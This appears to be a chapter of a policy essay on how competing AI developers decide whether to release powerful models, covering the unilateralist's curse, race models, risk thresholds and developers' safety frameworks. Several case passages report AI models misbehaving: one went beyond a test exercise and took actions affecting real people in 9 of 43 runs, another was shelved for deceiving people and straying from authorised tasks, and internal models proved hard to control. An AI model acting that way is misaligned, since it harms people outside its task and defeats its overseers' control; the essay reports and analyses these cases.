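So far, we have assumed that a single developer has the only copy of the system, so its decision alone determines whether the system is released. If five developers have similar systems, the public faces the danger as soon as any one of them releases its system, however careful the other four are.

### The unilateralist's curse

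In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many others could have done the same earlier but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a problem that arises whenever any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, each will misjudge the step's value a little, and the person with the highest estimate will act. That estimate is usually too high, even when the average is about right.

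Take five developers with systems like the one in the running example. Suppose p is really 0.3%, so that publishing the weights would cost 10,000 more lives a year than it saved. Each developer makes its own estimate and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that somebody publishes is 67%. In general, if each of N developers has a chance e of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is:

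1 − (1 − e)^N

With ten developers it is 89%, and with twenty it is 99%. None of them needs to be greedy or reckless.

The 67% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent, but developers often rely on the same benchmarks, research and outside testers. If all five trusted a single test that passes a dangerous system 20% of the time, the chance of release would be 20%. If there is an even chance that they all rely on that test and otherwise judge independently, the chance of release is about 44%. Shared errors make a lone mistake less likely, but they also make agreement less reassuring, because five developers who call a system safe based on the same test provide no more evidence than one.

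### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should reduce how often they act alone by just enough to cancel the excess. The developers could pool their evidence, vote, let one of them decide for all, or each demand stronger evidence before acting. The table applies these rules to the case of the five developers, and to one where the system is beneficial and each developer has an 80% chance of recognising that. The rows for stronger and pooled evidence assume that the developers' estimates follow a bell curve around the true value.

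| Rule | Chance that a harmful system is released | Chance that a beneficial system is released |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows its own judgement | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Each demands stronger evidence | 20% | 97% |
| One developer decides for all | 20% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 6% | 94% |
| All pool their evidence and use the average estimate | 3% | 97% |
| Release only if all five agree | 0.03% | 33% |

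Pooling evidence works best here, but companies guard their test results, and some findings, such as a working method of misuse, are dangerous to share. A vote requires less sharing, but the developers who lose it have to respect the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next year had settled on guidelines. But a vote does no better than letting one developer decide if all five rely on the same faulty test.

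Each developer can demand stronger evidence without contacting its rivals. In the table, each developer sets its standard so high that a harmful system would pass only 4.4% of the time. The standard should rise with the number of developers, because each one adds another chance of a mistake.

A developer could also reason that its choice matters only if nobody else releases, and that the others' restraint would suggest they have seen bad signs. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would release whatever their evidence, so the absence of a release would reveal nothing about the system. The stable solution is to release on favourable evidence only some of the time. If harmful and beneficial systems are equally likely and both mistakes are equally bad, each of the five developers should release on favourable evidence about 44% of the time.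 The chance of release is then 37% for a harmful system and 89% for a beneficial one. A majority vote would make release less likely for a harmful system and more likely for a beneficial one.

### When caution blocks a good release

The table's last row shows the opposite problem. If any one developer can block a release, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and two thirds of beneficial systems stay unused. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. In the running example, if p is really 0.05%, 15,000 more people die each year when a block keeps everyone from using the system than under general release. A treaty that required every country's consent would risk losses of this kind.

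Majorities can block good actions too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against doing so. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote, including people affected by the decision, might have favored the leak. A vote among AI developers could instead be biased toward release, because people who thought the system too dangerous to build would have no vote.

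*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that progress has often come from people such as Ignaz Semmelweis who defied their contemporaries, and that dissenters already face enough pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done harm in the past, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars may once have been too deferential for other reasons.

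Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he thinks future AI belongs to all three. By contrast, a chemist who recommends a doubtful malaria drug for further study does little harm, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. Developers therefore have a strong reason to defer to others before publishing weights, and a weaker one before a hosted release that they can switch off.

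### "If we do not release, others will"

A philosophy teacher reports in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that students who grasp the danger of superintelligence often ask why people are still building it. A common answer is that a rival would build it anyway. Applied to a release, the argument is:

1. A rival will soon release a similar system, whatever we do.
2. The rival's release would be more dangerous than ours.
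3. Our release would not make the rival move faster or take more risks.
4. So we should release.

There is good evidence that rival developers are often close in capability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The true gap may be wider, because *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which are the ones a release decision is about.

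A harmful release is still wrong even when a rival is close behind. Suppose p is 0.3% and a rival will publish an equally dangerous and equally useful system in three months. If the developer's own system makes no difference after that, releasing it now would lose about 2,500 lives in total, rather than 10,000 a year. A limited release would save about 1,250 lives over the same three months.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the rival is more dangerous, which is easy to believe without much evidence. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Tan (2025) notes in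 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified competing at the frontier partly by a belief that they would be safer than their rivals, which can't be true of all three.

If the belief is true, a safer release still helps only if it keeps people from using the more dangerous system. Ordinary customers might choose the safer product, but someone who wants to make a pathogen would choose whichever system has the weaker safeguards. The safer release therefore protects nobody from that person unless the rival gives up its own release.

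The claim that a release does not speed up rivals is the hardest to check. A release shows competitors what is possible, gives them outputs to train on and takes their customers until they respond. A steady gap of a few months between leaders and followers would be consistent with copying, but also with independent progress. The effect could be large. If the developer's release made a rival system with a p of 0.5% arrive six months earlier, and that system would cause a net 30,000 deaths a year, the earlier arrival alone would cause a net 15,000 deaths.

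### Shared harm and private gain

The curse can arise even among developers who care only about the common good, and real developers also consider profits. Suppose general release would earn the developer $10 billion a year, and a disaster would destroy the whole company, worth $1 trillion. At p = 0.3%, the company's expected loss is $3 billion a year, so it gains $7 billion by releasing. Society loses 10,000 lives a year on balance, or $142 billion at the US government's value of $14.2 million a life. Whenever p is between 0.2% and 1%, the company expects to gain from a release that would, on average, take more lives than it saves. Conversely, a developer may have no financial reason to release a system that would save many lives in poor countries but earn nothing.

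Competition narrows this gap for some harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, because safer products are often better products. It finds less reason to expect this for catastrophes, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities. Making the company liable for deaths would help, but a company worth $1 trillion can't pay $142 trillion for ten million deaths.

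A rival can remove even the company's selfish reason for caution. Tan models two players racing to deploy AGI, where the winner takes the whole prize but a catastrophe hurts both equally. Suppose the prize is worth 30, deployment costs 10, and the system is safe with a probability of 80%:

| | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe costs each player 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
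| A catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |
| The same, if the player thinks the rival's system is only 70% safe | −186 | −300 | 114 |

Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change the advantage of deploying first, because the player expects the same danger whether or not it deploys first. In the last row, the player thinks it is safer than its rival, so fear of a catastrophe increases the advantage. If both players think this, both have an extra reason to hurry.

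These results assume that the rival will certainly deploy. If each player were sure that the other would hold back, both would score 0 by waiting, which is better than −6. For a similar reason, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful than Tan, concluding that pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

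### What race models add

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a 2016 model of a race between AI developers. In the model, a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, but firms still cut back on safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages their competitors to do the same.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more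 computing power always speeds up the race, but it can make the outcome safer when the number of firms is below the critical number.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs, using illustrative numbers and covering the same period as Gan's model of safety deadlines. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by 2.5.

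| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but a lead wins nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule binds all three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

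Each of the three labs races because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates and because it hopes to take the prize from the others. For these two reasons together, a racing lab will delay another month only if that adds 33 times as much safety as the three would require if they chose jointly.

The model explains why labs might race, but it isn't evidence of how fast real labs do. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% on capabilities and sets the value of a lead to produce that result. If the forecasting group's 75% figure were 25%, a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, so 69 months is the best pace for the labs' owners but may not be best for society.

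Gan calculates that if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. The model also deals with loss of control, while the running example deals with misuse, so the result doesn't support publishing weights in that example.

Rules about safety work have less effect than rules about speed. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. If such audits led Gan's three labs to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the labs would also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. An agreement on speed would need its own safeguards. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version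 of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) warn that helping powerful groups to cooperate can be bad for everyone else, and companies that meet to agree on speed could also agree on prices.

A lab that slows down alone still does some good. If one of Gan's three labs adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their spending on capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, however, slowing down only slightly can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway. A developer can achieve more by promising to go further if its rivals do the same and let outsiders check. Anthropic has cited competitors' behaviour as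 a reason for making some of its own commitments conditional.

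## How have AI developers weighed release in practice?

Anthropic's conditional commitments are part of its safety framework, a public document in which a developer states which dangers would lead it to add safeguards or withhold a model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable. Most of the thresholds developers use are based on what a model can do, and few specify how much risk the company will accept.

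### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm. In the running example, the limit might be that no release may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people.

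Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose choosing a risk threshold first and deriving a capability threshold from it. Suppose the risk threshold is a 0.1% chance of disaster a year, 50 people a year would try to make a pathogen with the model's help, and one success in 100 would cause the disaster. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the yearly chance of disaster is p = 50 × s × 1/100, which is below 0.1% when s is below 0.2%. The developer then finds the test score at which a novice's chance of success reaches 0.2% and uses it as the capability threshold. If filters stop nine attempts in ten, s can rise to 2%.

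Setting a limit on risk in advance prevents a company from seeing the estimate first and then deciding that it is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit also lets the company compare them, so that it doesn't spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks while neglecting a larger biological risk. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it was to do so, which can make a capability threshold too strict.

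The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. If 500 people would try instead of 50, the acceptable value of s falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A risk threshold also creates an incentive to estimate low. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate each step, so that none controls the total. Somebody also has to decide which of a general-purpose model's effects the developer should answer for, and how much a life is worth. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make such value judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

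They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company could be required to notify its board or a regulator when its estimate of a risk exceeds the threshold. Until these estimates improve, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risks.

That advantage is shrinking. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In July 2026 the company admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it so that a steady overall pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The evaluation group METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible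 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a maximum probability for each severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | No second limit given |
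| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked out what the benefits would justify.

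A risk limit that suits lorries carrying chlorine would give odd results for AI, because it does not include the benefits a medical AI system might bring to patients. The upper British limit for dangerous substances allows 0.1 expected deaths a year (1,000 × 1/10,000). For a disaster that kills 10 million people, that is equivalent to a probability of 1 in 100 million a year. General release at p = 0.05% would carry 50,000 times that probability, even though it would be expected to save a net 15,000 lives a year.

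Maritime regulators tried to account for benefits by calculating how much revenue airlines earn for each death aviation causes, and applying the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues note that revenue would miss much of AI's value, such as basic scientific discoveries.

Between the two limits, many regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing it until the sacrifice needed to go further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. In the running example at p = 0.1%, moving from general to limited release prevents 9,000 expected deaths a year but gives up 12,000 lives saved. A straight count favours general release, but this rule favours limited release, because 12,000 is only a third more than 9,000 and so hardly grossly disproportionate. If "grossly" means three times as much, the rule favours limited release whenever p is above about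 0.044%, whereas a straight count does so only above about 0.13%. In effect, the rule then counts a death caused by the system as three times as bad as one the system fails to prevent.

### What the developers' policies require

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to do alone.

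Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, keeps the main structure of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026). It contains two promises to delay that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections or delay until it does. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

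Under the policy, Anthropic aims to ensure that, for the world at large, its models' benefits outweigh their downsides. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining whether and why the benefits justify the risks. If it considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also describe its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to obtain regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

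This is a useful check on the "others will do it anyway" argument, but the basic test is weak because a developer could pass it without asking whether a narrower release would be better.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange about the policy between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including using strict biological filters and delaying its Mythos model. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but not what it would do in a case where the old policy required a pause and the new one doesn't.

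Other developers give benefits a different role. Ziosi and colleagues describe Meta's 2025 framework as assessing both risks and benefits, but with thresholds that lead to "do not release" or "stop development" when crossed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead requires stronger safeguards as a system's abilities increase. Decisions under it depend mainly on whether those safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough, which leaves little room for weighing benefits. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

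### Why cost-benefit analysis fits poorly

In an April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to these decisions because it works badly when safety is critical and uncertainty is high, and doesn't account well for effects on the public good or for harms that nobody can quantify.

These are good reasons to distrust a single total. But setting a threshold still requires deciding how much risk the benefits are worth. That decision just comes earlier, when the developer may know less about the model but has less reason to favour a particular answer.

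There is even less agreement on how to limit overall risk. If a developer sets a limit of 0.1% a year for each of five independent kinds of disaster, and its model comes just under every limit, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 0.5% a year. US rocket regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers at launch, and later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI developers have no agreed way of adding up a cyberattack, a pandemic and a loss of privacy. Some standards let an operator accept one risk in return for an equal or greater reduction elsewhere, but that requires a common measure for the two.

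The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin to cover errors in testing and later improvements in a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks often omit this margin. If an estimate of p could be ten times too low, a developer that wants to keep p below 0.13% should act when the estimate reaches 0.013%.

### GPT-2 and open weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs. The company feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

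In the meantime, OpenAI and its research partners looked for misuse, built detectors for the generated text and tested how convincing it was. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model.

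The stages provided some evidence about harms that appear quickly, though nobody could withdraw a version once it was published. The small difference in credibility was a good reason to think the last step would add little danger. But OpenAI never published a probability of harm or an estimate of the benefits lost during the nine-month delay. With a model this weak, neither releasing too early nor waiting too long would have done much harm.

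In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported on whether to restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. It could recommend restrictions, active support for openness, or monitoring. Because it thought the evidence too thin to settle the matter, it left developers free to publish and recommended that the government collect more evidence, decide which indicators would call for action, and keep the ability to act.

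Monitoring lets the government restrict future open-weight models but not those already released. The policy was reasonable for the models of 2024 because they probably added little danger. For later models, it works only if officials notice a dangerous ability in closed models and act before open models catch up. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by only months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

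In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. General release would have helped attackers as much as defenders. Keeping the model internal would have left the flaws in place until somebody else found them. Anthropic chose a limited release, called Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain or protect important software, so they could fix flaws first.

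The policy's capability thresholds did not require the company to restrict the model. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks, the danger that led to the restriction. The company deserves credit for acting anyway, but outsiders could not have predicted its decision from the policy.

In the system card, a document describing the model and its tests, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but acknowledged that this involved "judgment calls". Anthropic had also relied on judgment in assessing an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR observed that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic's finding that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its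 own staff.

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic widened the release by extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its web page *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier* (2026). By June 10, Anthropic had also used the page to announce a new model, Fable 5, which went on general release with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks.

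Testing a related model, Mythos 5, itself caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned off the cyber safeguards and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A developer that holds a model back to test it still takes some risk, which the running example leaves out by scoring holding back at zero.

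Safeguards can also fail through carelessness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months. If a similar mistake in the running example left an eighth of users without the controls that remove 90% of the danger, limited release would keep about 21% of the danger instead of 10%. It would then stop being worthwhile at p = 0.38% instead of 0.8%. The real lapse probably mattered less than the one in this example, because contractors are less likely than anonymous users to want a weapon.

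### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that its models might pursue harmful goals. It relies on several claims, including that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a resulting catastrophe. Such phrases can cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" leaves a 30% to 50% chance of failure, the product is between 0.3% and 2.5%. That isn't an estimate of the real danger, since a misaligned model might never attempt a catastrophe. But with p in that range, the developer in the running example couldn't tell whether to choose limited release or hold back.

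Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

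The reason a model is judged safe matters more for future decisions than the judgment itself. If the model is safe because it is well aligned, there is some hope that a more capable successor trained in the same way will be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much damage, developers need a new safety argument for each new model.

The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it made no redactions. METR later had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers who want to check them have to trust METR's account of evidence they can't see.

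### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased models

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, as Reuters reported on September 28. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI could have released it with warnings or tighter monitoring, but instead released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

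This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a commercially important release. The public does not know how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI weighed the lost benefits. Those losses were probably modest, because users waited only a few weeks for a successor. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if fixing a model took two years and a rival was ready to launch.

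Developers may soon face a harder choice. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought further work could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

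The report does not establish how many employees hold this view, and worried staff may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But these employees have seen the models, which almost nobody else has. Anthropic's reply is correct about internal use. A model that might escape control can do damage from inside the company, while the public gets few of the benefits. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, but that could be a month after staff begin using the model.

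### Benefits without numbers

The documents treat harms and benefits very differently. According to its contents list, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has about four pages on benefits, starting on page 87, and puts both the overall risk assessment and the comparison of risks with benefits on page 91. The headings under benefits cover especially valuable uses of AI, making safety practices practical, and informing the world about AI. The last two are mostly benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. They would be much the same whether Anthropic released a particular model to everyone or only to selected partners, so they can't help it choose between those options.

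The August report's conclusion was similar. According to a summary on the investment site Webull, Anthropic said that its models still passed a "societal cost-benefit test". But Anthropic has not published how much benefit it thinks would justify a given loss of privacy, so someone who values privacy more highly than the company does can't work out whether the models would still pass.

Exchange rates do appear indirectly, in definitions of how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe or severe harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and OpenAI's framework each give a number of casualties and an amount of damage, as did the survey of 272 experts described earlier. Dividing one by the other gives a rough rate:

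| Source | Casualties | Economic damage | Implied value of one casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million, taking 2,000 casualties and $200 billion |

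The highest rate is a thousand times the lowest. These definitions set out what deserves attention and were probably not meant to price a life. Still, a company using the first definition would worry about money much sooner, relative to deaths, than one using the third.

Developers have a reasonable defence for not stating their rates. Nobody knows how many lives a general-purpose model will save, and multiplying a guess by an arbitrary rate would produce a figure that looks more scientific than it is. A company could also choose its rates after seeing which ones favoured release. Koessler and colleagues raise the same concern about risk estimates, which a company can bias towards the answer it wants while adding a "veneer of plausibility".

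In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors punished companies more heavily if they had weighed safety costs against lives before an accident, and that a company's use of a higher value for life led to larger damages awards. A developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep such a calculation out of a public report.

The defence justifies withholding one exact rate better than it justifies publishing no rate at all. A company could instead publish a range, which would imply less precision, and if it had to do so before testing a model, it could not adjust the range to fit the results. Fear of lawsuits is a better reason for a company not to be the first to publish than for a regulator not to require the same disclosure from every company.
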